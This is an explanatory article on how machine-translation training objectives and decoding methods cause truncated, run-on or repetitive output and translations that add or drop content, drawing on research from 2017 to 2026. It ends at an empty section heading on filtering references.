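# How training objectives in machine translation shape length and fidelity, and why models still add or drop content

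## What a translation model learns from, and what counts as added or dropped content

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of a text in one human language, the source, into another language. Neural networks took over most of this work in the second half of the 2010s. The early ones could only translate. Large language models, which learn to continue text of every kind and translate on request, have since joined them. Both kinds of system write fluent sentences, but both sometimes add content that is not in the source or leave out content that is. A reader who does not know the source language is unlikely to notice. The training objective, the number that a training run pushes up or down, explains much of this behavior, because training improves a model only as measured by that number.

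In mathematical terms a translation model is a conditional probability distribution. Given a source text x, it assigns a probability P(y|x) to every possible translation y, and translating means searching for a y with a high probability. Nobody can list all possible sentences, so the model builds the probability up token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, gives the Japanese sentence "kare wa ringo wo tabeta", in English "he ate an apple". Taking each word as one token, the calculation runs:

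P(y|x) = P(he | x) × P(ate | x, he) × P(an | x, he ate) × P(apple | x, he ate an) × P(end | x, he ate an apple)

The last factor is the probability of the end token, a special token that the model produces to end its output. In this basic design, the position of the end token determines the length of the translation, and no separate component sets it.

The model learns these probabilities from a parallel corpus, a large collection of source texts, each paired with a translation. That translation, usually written by a human, is called the reference. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token of the reference, summed over the sentence. If the five factors above are 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their product is about 0.19 and the loss, in natural logarithms, is about 1.64. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce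 the loss over the whole corpus.

### Reference, source and earlier model

Discussions of fidelity can easily confuse three comparisons: the output with the reference, the output with the source, and the trained model with an earlier version of itself. Cross-entropy compares the model's predictions with the reference and uses the source only as input. A quality estimation (QE) reward is a learned score that compares the output with the source and needs no reference; reinforcement learning trains the model to raise this score. The KL penalty that often accompanies a reward compares the model's probabilities with those of a copy from before that round of training, so it limits drift but doesn't check the output against the source or the reference.

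Reference translations are often not exact renderings of their sources, so matching the reference is not the same as matching the source. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. These included the competition's human reference translations, which did worse on additions than the machine translations. From English to German, the human translations received 0.067 penalty points per segment (one or more sentences) for added content, and the machine translations received 0.025. From Chinese to English, the figures were 0.110 and 0.025, and the human translations also did worse on omissions, at 0.646 against 0.505. With all error types combined, the human translations were clearly better. Freitag and colleagues suspect that human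 translators sometimes give up a little accuracy for fluency. If a reference contains an addition, a model that reproduces the reference word for word will have a low loss even though its output contains the same addition.

Evaluation has the same problem. For Chinese to English, the WMT organisers had crowd workers compare each output with a human reference instead of the Chinese source, and the resulting ranking of systems correlated negatively with the professionals' ranking. The crowd workers' lack of training may explain part of this, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of comparing with a reference.

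### Additions, omissions and over-generation

The professional translators used MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a standard catalogue of translation errors. An addition is information in the translation that is not in the source, and an omission is source content missing from the translation. Both are accuracy errors, and according to the MQM issue list in the archives of the web standards body W3C, an annotator can assess accuracy only by comparing the translation with the source. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) treats the two errors as opposite failures of coverage. A translation with the right coverage contains exactly as much information as it needs to convey the source.

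Over-generation is a broader term than addition. It covers any output beyond what translating the source requires, including repetition, commentary on the translation, and text after the translation should have ended. A hallucination is a severe form of addition in which the output is partly or wholly detached from the source. Older papers use other terms, not always consistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) records "over-translation" as a name for the repeated appearance of words that were not in the source, and "under-translation" for skipping words that need translating. Vamvas and Sennrich point out that in MQM, "over-translation" means a translation is too specific and "under-translation" means it is not specific enough.

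Researchers who studied the earlier, translation-only networks mostly classified gross failures. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) separates oscillatory hallucinations, which repeat words and phrases, from fluent ones, and divides the fluent ones by severity. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) uses the same division, calling an output fully detached if the source supports none of its content and strongly detached if a significant proportion is unsupported. According to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), such failures are much rarer in translation than in summarisation or question answering, possibly because translation is less open-ended.

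Language models made a finer scale necessary, because their insertions can be a word or two long and read perfectly well. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, sorted the over-generations they met at the commercial translation provider Language Weaver into four categories:

- Oscillatory: the output repeats words, punctuation or symbols to an extreme. One Italian output consists of "aspetta" ("wait") over and over.
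- Detached: the output may be fluent, but all or almost all of its content is absent from the source. Refusals go here, such as an apology in which the model declines to translate the passage.
- Partially detached: a real translation comes with a chunk of other material, for instance the label "Translation into Italian:" in front of it.
- Minimally detached: the translation is fluent and largely correct, and only a couple of words have no basis in the source.

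Their example of the last category is an English sentence about the threat to world peace from the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation is accurate except that it attributes the programme to North Korea. The English sentence doesn't specify whether "its" refers to North Korea, Iran or some other state, and Vasileva and Sim remark that the insertion could be politically insensitive in some contexts. Two smaller cases come from their English-Italian test set. In one, a balcony's "view of the sea" becomes breathtaking, and in the other, a large colour screen becomes large and bright.

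The scale measures how much of the output is detached from the source, not how much harm it does. Anyone can spot and delete a stray "Translation into Italian:", but two added words naming a country can turn an unspecific accusation into a specific one. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Vasileva and Sim classify a friendly preface as partially detached, but they classify an output containing the Japanese for "1/3" and a remark that no translation is really needed as detached. The scale does not cover omissions.

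### When extra words are right

Good translators deliberately add words to state what the source leaves implicit but its context or situation makes clear, a practice translation scholars call explicitation. In *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation*, Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat (2023) give the example of Dominique de Villepin. A French text can name him without comment, but an English translator may introduce him as the former French Prime Minister. Similarly, "la Sambre" becomes "the Sambre river", "PP" becomes "People's Party (PP)", and "Felipe II" becomes "Philip II of Spain". The most common type of explicitation they found was adding a nationality.

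Han and colleagues searched for such cases in some 80,000 sentence pairs from Wikipedia, with French, Polish or Spanish on one side and English on the other. They looked for English words that had no counterpart in the other language and stood near the name of a person, place or thing with close ties to one country. Three translators judged each of the 924 selected candidates and accepted 227 by majority vote, or 0.2 to 0.4% of all sentence pairs, depending on the language. This share is better read as a lower bound, since the search covered only one kind of explicitation, near names of one kind. The Wikipedia sentences also may not be translations of each other.

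Language models also spell out abbreviations and implied words. In Italian translations that Vasileva and Sim examined, models expanded "NSW" to New South Wales, "DOJ" to the Department of Justice, and the British "A&E" to the Italian for emergency room. They translated "Al's was around the corner" as the equivalent of "Al's shop was around the corner". Translators confirmed that these expansions were correct.

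"Al's shop" and "North Korea's missile programme" both spell out something that the English leaves unsaid, but they differ in whether the surrounding text supports the added word. If the previous sentence had named North Korea, the Dutch version would be a harmless clarification. Under the MQM instructions that Freitag and colleagues gave their annotators, a translation that looks questionable alone but is fine in its document does not count as an error. If Al ran a bar, "shop" would be a mistake. Context of that sort could not justify the breathtaking view, because the writer of the source didn't make that claim.

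This is also why length alone can't show whether a translation has added or dropped content. Languages can use different numbers of words for the same meaning. The Japanese sentence about the apple has five words in Neubig's spelling and its English translation has four, while one Italian translation needs three words ("avranno a disposizione") for the English "get". Idioms can change the count further. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) compares two French versions of "He survived by the skin of his teeth". A conventional translation system translated it literally, while GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote "Il a survécu de justesse", which is what a French speaker would say. The table gives the length ratio (words in the translation divided by words in the source) for some of these examples, counting words by the spaces between them.

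| Source | Translation | Words | Length ratio | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on "its" missile programme | Dutch, naming North Korea | 18 → 20 | 1.11 | addition |
| "Al's was around the corner" | "il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo" | 5 → 7 | 1.40 | correct |
| "NSW government architect" | "architetto del governo del New South Wales" | 3 → 7 | 2.33 | correct |
| "He survived by the skin of his teeth" | "Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents" | 8 → 9 | 1.13 | too literal |
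| The same | "Il a survécu de justesse" | 8 → 5 | 0.63 | natural |

The one real addition in the table has the ratio closest to 1.

### Three ways of measuring, and what gets past each

The length ratio is still useful over thousands of sentences, where it will show that a system has begun to cut translations short or run on. It needs no reference translation or bilingual reader. Neubig describes a way to work out which lengths are normal by taking all training pairs whose source has a given number of words and counting how often each translation length occurs. These lengths usually vary enough that a two-word insertion stays within the normal range. An omission and an addition of equal size leave the length unchanged.

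Word alignment comes closer to content. A program matches each source word with the words in the translation that render it, and whatever has no partner is suspect. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) counts unaligned words on both sides, with unaligned translation words serving as a sign of material inserted without any basis in the source. The trouble is that free translation leaves words without partners too. When GPT-3 wrote "de justesse", the English "skin" matched nothing, although no meaning had gone missing. On 5,712 English sentences with idioms, Raunak and colleagues found that an OpenAI language model of the time left 18.1% of source words unaligned, against 13.7% for Microsoft's commercial translator, and yet it scored slightly higher on COMET-QE, a quality estimation score. So a lower share of aligned words went together with translations that were, by that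 score, no worse. (COMET-QE may itself mark down free translation, as they note, in which case the real gap in quality would be larger.)

Unaligned words are just as ambiguous on the target side. Han and colleagues had to give their annotators three labels for unaligned English words: additional information, paraphrase, and translation error or noise. The aligner also makes mistakes, and in the "get" example it left part of the Italian phrase unaligned. Stray unaligned words are so common that Vasileva and Sim's alignment check flags only two or more in a row, so a single unaligned "breathtaking" passes.

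Researchers trust human error annotation more than any other measure. In Freitag and colleagues' procedure, professional translators see the source and the translation in document context, highlight errors, and give each one a category and a severity. A major error counts for 5 points, a minor one for 1, and minor punctuation for 0.1. Three annotators rate every segment, and their scores are averaged. Some of the rules are sensible for ranking systems but hide additions. Annotators mark at most the five most severe errors per segment, so a small insertion in a bad translation may go unrecorded. If the output has nothing to do with the source, they mark the whole segment as "Non-translation", at 25 points, and record no other error, so a completely detached hallucination is never counted as an addition.

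Annotators also miss errors and disagree with each other. Vamvas and Sennrich found additions or omissions that all three professional annotators had overlooked. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of MQM annotators is about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which is higher than simpler rating methods achieve. Vamvas and Sennrich also showed highlighted passages to two linguists per language pair, who found it harder to agree on what was wrong with a passage than on whether it was badly translated. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.54 for English to German and 0.45 for Chinese to English on whether the translation was bad, but only 0.32 and 0.13 on the follow-up question of what exactly was wrong.

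## How cross-entropy teaches a model when to stop

Written out for a source x and a reference y₁, y₂, …, y_T, whose last token y_T is the end token, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

During training, the model makes each of these predictions given the correct earlier tokens, so it never has to continue its own output. Stopping is one of the T predictions, and the loss gives it the same weight as predicting a comma.

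If a reference translation has 20 words, each a single token, and the model gives the end token a probability of 0.9 in the right place, that token adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), to the total loss. Averaged over all 21 tokens, this is about 0.005 per token. If the system writes by sampling, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, one in ten of the outputs that reach the end of the sentence will run on. More training might raise the probability to 0.99 and cut this to one in a hundred, but the average loss would fall by less than 0.005. Raising the probability of any one of the 20 words from 0.5 to 0.55 would lower the loss by the same amount, though hardly any reader would notice the change.

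A tendency to stop too early raises the loss just as little. If the end token gets 1% of the probability at each of the 20 positions before the correct end, the average loss rises by only about 0.01 per token, but 18% of sampled outputs end before the sentence is complete.

Networks learn to judge length fairly well despite this weak signal. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) recounts an earlier experiment on a translation network in which a single internal unit worked as a counter. Its value fell as the network read the source and rose again as the network wrote the translation. The probability of the end token rose sharply around the time the value returned to zero.

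### Empty translations

The best-documented length error in translation-only networks is output that is too short, which appears when a system searches hard for a probable translation. Greedy search picks the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial translations, so it usually finds an output with a higher total probability. Both aim for the single most probable output, called the mode of the distribution. A wider beam comes closer to the mode, but according to *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), it improves translations only up to a point. The best beam size was 4 for Czech to English and around 30 for English to Romanian, and large beams made translations worse. Neubig explains that these models tend to give short sentences a higher probability, and that a wider beam is better at finding them.

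Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the mode, the model's most probable translation. Checking every candidate is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a partial translation can only lose probability as it grows, so the search can safely drop any that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. They tested it on translating 2,169 English news sentences into German, and for 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was only the end token. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in wording with the reference, was 30.3 with a beam of 10 and 2.1 with exact search.

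Greedy search and beam search with a beam of 10 never returned an empty output. Greedy search failed to find the mode for 73.6% of the sentences and beam search for 57.7%, and these failures kept the translations usable. The mode was empty more often for longer sentences, and almost always for those above 40 tokens. Three other networks, two of them with quite different designs, had empty modes for 25.8% to 47.7% of the sentences. Of these three, the network with the best BLEU score had the lowest rate.

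Forbidding empty outputs still left many translations too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many were only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. These may be worse failures of fidelity than empty outputs, which are obviously wrong, because a fluent sentence that covers half the source could pass for a complete translation.

### Why the empty output can be the most probable

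Part of the explanation is that a translation's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are all negative, so each further token lowers the total. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, describe this as a budget. Their example is a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in pairs rowing, for which the empty translation scores −10.1. A full translation can win only if its total stays above −10.1, and the correct one has fallen below that by the third step. Greedy search still returns a proper sentence because the end token ranks only 622nd among the candidates for the first position, but a beam of 1,000 would keep it.

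Murray and Chiang trace the budget problem to label bias, a known weakness of models that assign probabilities step by step. If such a model overestimates the beginning of an output, later steps can't correct it. A finished output is the extreme case, since it has no later tokens over which its probability could spread. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object that label bias properly concerns models that receive their input piece by piece, whereas a translation network reads the whole source before writing. They may well be right about the term, but the budget arithmetic holds either way.

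The budget doesn't explain why the end token has any noticeable probability in first position. Shi and colleagues had removed every pair with an empty side from their English-German training data, so the model was never trained on an empty reference. One answer is that cross-entropy barely penalizes this probability. In their German-English model, trained with plain cross-entropy, the empty output had an average log-probability of −8.94, or about 1 in 7,600. Reducing that probability to zero would lower the loss on a sentence by about 0.00013 nats.

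Most translation networks of the period did not train with plain cross-entropy, however. They used label smoothing. In plain cross-entropy, the ideal prediction gives the reference token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Label smoothing lowers the first figure, usually to 0.9, and spreads the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary to keep the network from becoming overconfident. The loss for one token becomes

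L = −(1 − ε) log P(reference token) − [ε / (V − 1)] × (sum of log P over all other tokens)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and ε is usually 0.1. Shi and colleagues trained the same models with and without smoothing. For German to English, the average log-probability of a reference token was −0.40 without it and −0.51 with it. For a translation of 20 words, again counting each word as one token, this is enough to change the winner:

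| Training | 20-word translation | Empty output | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 20 × −0.40 = −8.0 | −8.94 | the translation |
| With label smoothing | 20 × −0.51 = −10.2 | −9.41 | the empty output |

Smoothing slightly lowered the probability of the empty output here, but it lowered the probability of the full translation more. At these averages, the empty output is more probable than any translation longer than 22 tokens without smoothing, and smoothing reduces that threshold to 18 tokens. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's result for long sentences. On 200 test sentences with a beam of 512, 43.0% of outputs were already empty without smoothing, and smoothing raised the share to 52.5%.

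*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) works out the effect in general terms. Smoothing multiplies the probability of each token by about 0.9, so each token lowers the translation's log-probability by an extra 0.105 nats. It also keeps the end token's probability from falling below 0.1/V at any position, where V is the vocabulary size. As a result, with a vocabulary of 32,000, a perfectly trained model would give any translation of more than 121 tokens a lower probability than the empty output, however long the source was.

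Shi and colleagues then reversed the smoothing at translation time. For English to German with a beam of 200, the correction that theory recommends raised BLEU from 37.2 to 38.0, and a far stronger one raised it to 39.3. A model trained without smoothing also got worse as the beam widened, from 40.3 at size 4 to 38.2 at size 200, a drop that smoothing can't have caused. In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) found that smoothing had essentially no effect on length under beam search. Their German-English training set had about 206,000 sentence pairs, against 4.5 million for Shi and colleagues, which may partly explain the disagreement.

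Shi and colleagues' other explanation, that sentences of all lengths share one end token, seems to account for more. A network computes a token's probability by comparing its current internal state with a fixed vector for that token. The end token has only one such vector, which has to match the state after 5 words in one sentence and after 40 in another. The end token therefore also gets some probability at positions where no training sentence ended, including the first.

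To test this, they gave every length its own end token, 512 in all. A seven-token reference ended with the token "end-7", and a seven-token output had to end with it too. In the German-English model, the log-probability of stopping immediately fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The new end tokens were also exempt from label smoothing, but removing smoothing altogether had only brought the share down to 43.0%, so most of the improvement must come from the separate tokens. With a beam of 512, the outputs were still too short, with 74% as many tokens as the references, up from 26%.

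If probability spills over between lengths, empty outputs should be more common where translation lengths are harder to predict, and Shi and colleagues found that they were. Without smoothing, 42.5% of their English-German outputs were empty, compared with 2.0% of their Japanese-Chinese ones. Predicting the target length from the source length was as hard as choosing among 27 equally likely lengths for English-German, and among 12 for Japanese-Chinese. When they kept only the English-German training pairs whose target length was among the most frequent 75% for that source length, empty outputs fell to 20.0%. Keeping the most frequent 50% reduced them to 1.0%. The filter may also have reduced empty outputs by removing badly matched pairs.

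*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a model with no faults could have a bad output as its most probable one. Suppose a source has 20 equally good translations, and in the training data one of ten bad outputs sometimes replaces the reference. A good translation stays the most probable output as long as this happens less than a third of the time. But if there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good outputs, as there might be for a long text, each is so improbable that one bad reference in a trillion is more than enough to make a bad output the most probable. The paper's measurements are consistent with this argument. In a Chinese-English translation model, the probability of the empty output fell as sources got longer, but the empty output was more often the most probable one, because the probability of any single good translation fell faster.

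This can't fully explain Shi and colleagues' results, since their English-German data contained no empty references. But it does explain why such a small amount of misplaced probability can determine which output ranks first.

### Length normalisation

Developers mostly dealt with short outputs by changing the score that the search maximises and leaving the training loss alone. Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens:

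score(y) = log P(y | x) / (number of tokens in y)

In the smoothed German-English example, the 20-word translation now scores −10.2 / 21, or about −0.49, counting the end token. The empty output scores much lower, at −9.41 / 1. Some systems instead add a constant γ, called a word reward, for each token. Murray and Chiang tuned γ on about a thousand sentences, raising it when outputs were shorter than their references and lowering it when they were longer.

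Both corrections work well against truncation. With a beam of 1,000 and no correction, Murray and Chiang's Russian-English system produced an empty output for 37.3% of sentences and scored 3.7 BLEU. Length normalisation raised the score to 25.3, and the word reward raised it to 25.7. The uncorrected system had scored 24.9 with a beam of 10. They conclude that wide beams harm translation almost entirely through their effect on length.

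But the corrections can make outputs too long. With a beam of 10 and no correction, English-French outputs were already 3% longer than the references, and normalisation raised that to 6%. The word reward, γ, also needs a new value for each system and beam size. The best γ for Russian-English was 0.716 at a beam of 10 and 0.562 at 1,000, while the best for French-English at a beam of 10 was 1.20.

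More seriously, dividing by length adds no information about content. Stahlberg and Byrne ran their exact search with length normalisation on about half of their test set. Lengths returned to normal, but BLEU reached only 36.4, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search with a beam of 10 and no normalisation. They take this as evidence that the correction hides a fault in the model instead of repairing it. Yoshida and colleagues point out that length normalisation can't catch a model that copies the source, because the copy is roughly the right length.

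### The case against looking for the most probable output

Eikema and Aziz think researchers have blamed the wrong thing. Cross-entropy trains a model to match the whole range of translations in the data, and the mode can represent that range poorly. "MAP decoding" in their title means searching for the mode. They trained models with plain cross-entropy for German, Sinhala and Nepali, each to and from English, and drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence.

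For sentences held back from the training data, the lengths of these samples matched the references reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually too short. The empty output appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of the sentences, depending on the language pair, and in those cases it made up only 1.2 of the 1,000 samples on average. An output this rare can still be the most probable one, because every other output can be even rarer. For 37.0% of the English-German sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

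The evidence on length supports them. Riley and Chiang also drew 1,000 samples per sentence and found almost no length bias. The figures from Shi and colleagues are consistent with this, since one chance in 7,600 is a tiny error as measured by the loss and becomes a serious problem only when a search selects for it.

But average length is an easy test to pass, and single samples are not good translations. On German-English news, samples scored 26.6 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference, and beam search scored 39.4. Eikema and Aziz don't propose to publish random samples. They suggest minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that picks the sample most similar to all the others:

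chosen output = the h with the highest average of u(y₁, h), u(y₂, h), …, u(y_S, h)

Here y₁ to y_S are the samples, h is one of them, and u is a similarity measure, in this case METEOR. An empty output resembles nothing else in the set, so it has no chance of being chosen. With 30 samples, the method beat beam search for English to Nepali on text from outside the training domain (34.9 against 31.3) but lost for German-English news (37.3 against 39.4). The samples and the similarity measure were both small-scale choices, so these figures don't show the best the method can do.

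Minimum Bayes risk decoding protects against rare failures. But it compares outputs only with each other, not with the source, so if most samples contain the same unsupported phrase, a candidate with that phrase will score higher.

### Repetition and outputs that never end

When the end token gets too little probability, the model can write for too long. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that common decoding methods can run forever even if the model gives endless outputs a probability of zero. If the end token has a probability of at least ξ > 0 at every step and the system samples from the full distribution, the chance that it is still writing after t steps is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. But greedy search takes only the top-ranked token, so it never stops if the end token always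 ranks second, however small the gap. Beam search and sampling restricted to the top few tokens can also run forever if the end token always falls below the cut-off.

They tested this on text completion, a looser task than translation. Their networks were given the first ten tokens of a Wikipedia passage and generated the rest. With a simple recurrent network, an older design, 12.35% of the continuations produced by greedy search had not ended after 1,500 tokens. A beam of 4 reduced this to 0.25%, and continuations sampled from the full distribution always ended. GPT-2 did worse under greedy search, even after further training on Wikipedia text, with 37.91% of its continuations not ending within 500 tokens.

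Welleck and colleagues also built a version of GPT-2 in which the probability of the end token can only rise from one step to the next. All of its outputs ended, but its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 20.92 to 27.25, an increase in loss of about 0.26 nats per token. The ordinary GPT-2, which fails to stop more than a third of the time, therefore scores better on the measure used in training. Some of the increase surely comes from the crudeness of the fix, since the chance that a real text is about to end does not rise with every token. Welleck and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause of the failure to stop is that the model never generates an output during cross-entropy training, and they suggest training on whole outputs instead.

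Endless outputs are often repetitive, and Riley and Chiang showed that the source text does much to prevent repetition. They trained translation models on transcripts of TED talks. For each model, they cut every source sentence to a fixed percentage of its length but left the reference translations whole. With the full source, the outputs were no more repetitive than the human references, but they became more repetitive as more of the source was removed. Given one full German sentence, the model wrote that a child born in New Delhi today could expect to live as long as the world's richest man did a century ago. Given only the first tenth of that sentence, the model wrote "a child" eight times in a row.

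Cutting the source also made the length errors worse, in opposite directions. Greedy search produced outputs that were far too long, and wider beams produced outputs that were far too short. Riley and Chiang point out that a model that ignored context and gave each word its overall frequency would behave the same way. Its most probable output would be empty, because every output needs one end token and any further word lowers the probability. Greedy search with the same model would write "the" forever, because "the" is more common than the end token. Empty translations and endless loops could therefore both result from too little sensitivity to context, with the search method determining which appears. Riley and Chiang offer this only as the simplest explanation. Their experiment shows that in a well-trained translation network the source nearly eliminates repetition, though some bias towards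 short output remains.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods for language models, still describes beam search as prone to repetition but well suited to tasks such as translation, where output length is fairly predictable. In Riley and Chiang's experiment, wider beams produced less repetition, possibly because their outputs were shorter.

### The short-output bias in large language models

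At least one study has applied exact search to large language models. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable responses of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to 1,000 general instructions, and found that 70.7% were empty. The rate fell to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained further on instructions and answers. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the lower rates to training data that always contained a full response. Other odd outputs replaced some of the empty responses, such as a written placeholder for "no output", which was Alpaca's most probable response to 46 of the instructions.

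*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) concludes that the problem has not lessened as models have grown, and that an empty mode is more likely when the request is open-ended. Translation is less open-ended than most instructions, so the rate for translation could be lower, but the LLaMA experiment did not test translation. *Salute the Classic* (2024) used Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, trained further for German to English, and concluded that the trouble with wide beams may not apply to large language models. However, ordinary beam search can't establish what the mode is. Stahlberg and Byrne's search with a beam of 10 also gave no sign of empty translations.

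All of these language models date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published an exact-search measurement on a model from 2025 or later. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still cite studies from 2017 to 2019 as evidence that wide beams do harm.

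*Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) reports a contrary case, in which a translation system for Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, stopped mid-word when the input was very short. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 fixed this in all the short test cases. The narrower beam had discarded the complete word before its total score could overtake the fragment's. The system was a specialised translation model and the inputs were often single words, so the result is weak evidence about large language models or full sentences.

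It is therefore an open question whether current language models still give an empty or truncated translation the highest probability. This may matter less in practice now, because most text generation relies on sampling, which rarely produces the most probable output. When researchers began to use language models for translation, the opposite error drew attention. The multilingual model BLOOM, for example, often kept writing after the translation was complete.

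## Why cross-entropy lets fluent but unsupported text through

A translation that ends in the right place can still contain content that the source doesn't support. Cross-entropy training makes this likely in three ways. Some of the reference translations that the model learns to imitate contain such content. During training, the model always receives the preceding tokens from the reference, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. And it can often predict the next token from the preceding ones with little help from the source.

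### References that add or drop content

Take the German source "Die Brücke bleibt gesperrt" ("the bridge remains closed"), and suppose its reference reads "The bridge remains closed, police said." Nothing in the German mentions the police. Two imaginary models agree on every other token and differ only in what they expect after "closed":

| Token in the reference | Faithful model | Inventing model |
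|---|---|---|
| "," | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| "police" | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| "said" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Loss on these tokens (nats) | 8.29 | 2.00 |

The inventing model's loss is lower by 6.29 nats. If the reference had stopped after "closed", the faithful model's loss would have been lower, but only by 0.35 nats (assuming the faithful model gives the full stop a probability of 0.98 and the inventing model gives it 0.69). So the inventing model has the lower average loss when slightly more than 5% of the references for such sentences include the clause. If a tenth of them do, a perfectly trained model that samples its output will mention the police a tenth of the time. Beam search would usually leave the clause out, because stopping is more probable.

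The imbalance arises because the loss has no upper limit. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that a model giving zero probability to a single reference has an infinite loss, however good its other predictions are. They read 300 headlines from a dataset for training news summarisers and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would see. One headline, for example, gave Thursday as the day of a Microsoft software release. The headlines with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the supported ones, so a model can lower its loss considerably by learning to guess such details.

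Translation corpora collected from the web contain worse mismatches, including pairs whose sides are unrelated. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) tested how such pairs affect a translation network. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs from another corpus, in four patterns, to 160,000 German-English pairs from TED talks. They then checked the translations of 21 sentences by hand.

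| Mismatched pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | no hallucinations | 33.65 |
| Each source and each translation used once | 7 hallucinations | 33.75 |
| 21 translations, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training reference | 33.26 |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different translations | 16 outputs with repetition loops | 34.03 |
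| 21 pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | the wrong translations, word for word | 33.89 |

In the last two patterns, the training data included the 21 test sources with wrong translations, so failures there are unsurprising. Failures in the other two patterns are more worrying because the test sources were not in the training data. Given a sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, one model wrote that a football player had never experienced a victory like this. When a thousand unrelated sources have the same translation in training, a model can lower its loss only by ignoring what those sources mean. It falls into loops of common phrases when one source has a thousand different translations, because it can't predict any of them.

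BLEU scores barely reflected any of this, perhaps partly because the mismatched pairs and the 21 sentences were a different kind of text from the talks. The sample is also very small. In the opposite direction, English to German, the two patterns with unseen sources produced only three and two hallucinations.

Hallucinations can spread when a model's output becomes training data. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary text in the target language back into the source language to create extra training pairs. Raunak and colleagues back-translated a million English sentences and automatically estimated the number of hallucinations. The estimates were about 5,000 and 7,300 for the two models trained on unseen-source mismatches, and 3 and 12 for the other two noisy models. The method relies largely on finding identical translations of different sources and misses most repetition loops,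 so 3 and 12 may be undercounts.

Even a correct training pair can lead to hallucination if the model memorises it, which is another way of lowering the training loss. Raunak and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing how well models reproduced a reference with and without its pair in their training data. Putting one common word in front of the source caused hallucinations for 51 of the 100 most memorised pairs, compared with 1 of 100 random pairs. When they counted only exact reproduction as memorisation, the difference shrank to 8 versus 4.

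### Small differences in meaning

Most faulty references are closer to the police example than to the football player. *Beyond Noise* (Briakou and Carpuat, 2021) studies sentence pairs that are nearly equivalent but differ in a few words. Annotators had earlier found such differences in 40% of a sample from WikiMatrix, a corpus of matching sentences mined automatically from Wikipedia. Briakou and Carpuat took about 750,000 French-English pairs that a classifier had labeled equivalent and damaged them in controlled ways, by replacing words with more general or more specific ones, swapping phrases for others with the same grammatical form, or deleting a phrase from one side.

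Deleting a phrase from the source side of a training pair leaves the reference with an addition, and deleting one from the reference creates an omission. When 20% of the training pairs had such deletions, BLEU on translations into English fell only from 30.89 to 30.62. At 50%, it fell to 28.95. Replacing words in 50% of the pairs lowered it further, to 25.04.

Once at least half the training pairs were damaged, the outputs were longer than the references, partly because of repetition loops. One output read "I've never studied sculpture, engineering and architecture, and the engineering and architecture". Loops were also almost twice as frequent when naturally occurring differences affected 55% of the training pairs. Briakou and Carpuat suggest that training on divergent pairs leaves the model less certain of its next token, which harms beam search. They measured overall quality and repetition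 but did not count additions or omissions separately, so their results don't show how often a model trained on small additions adds content itself.

### Filtering, tagging and dropping references

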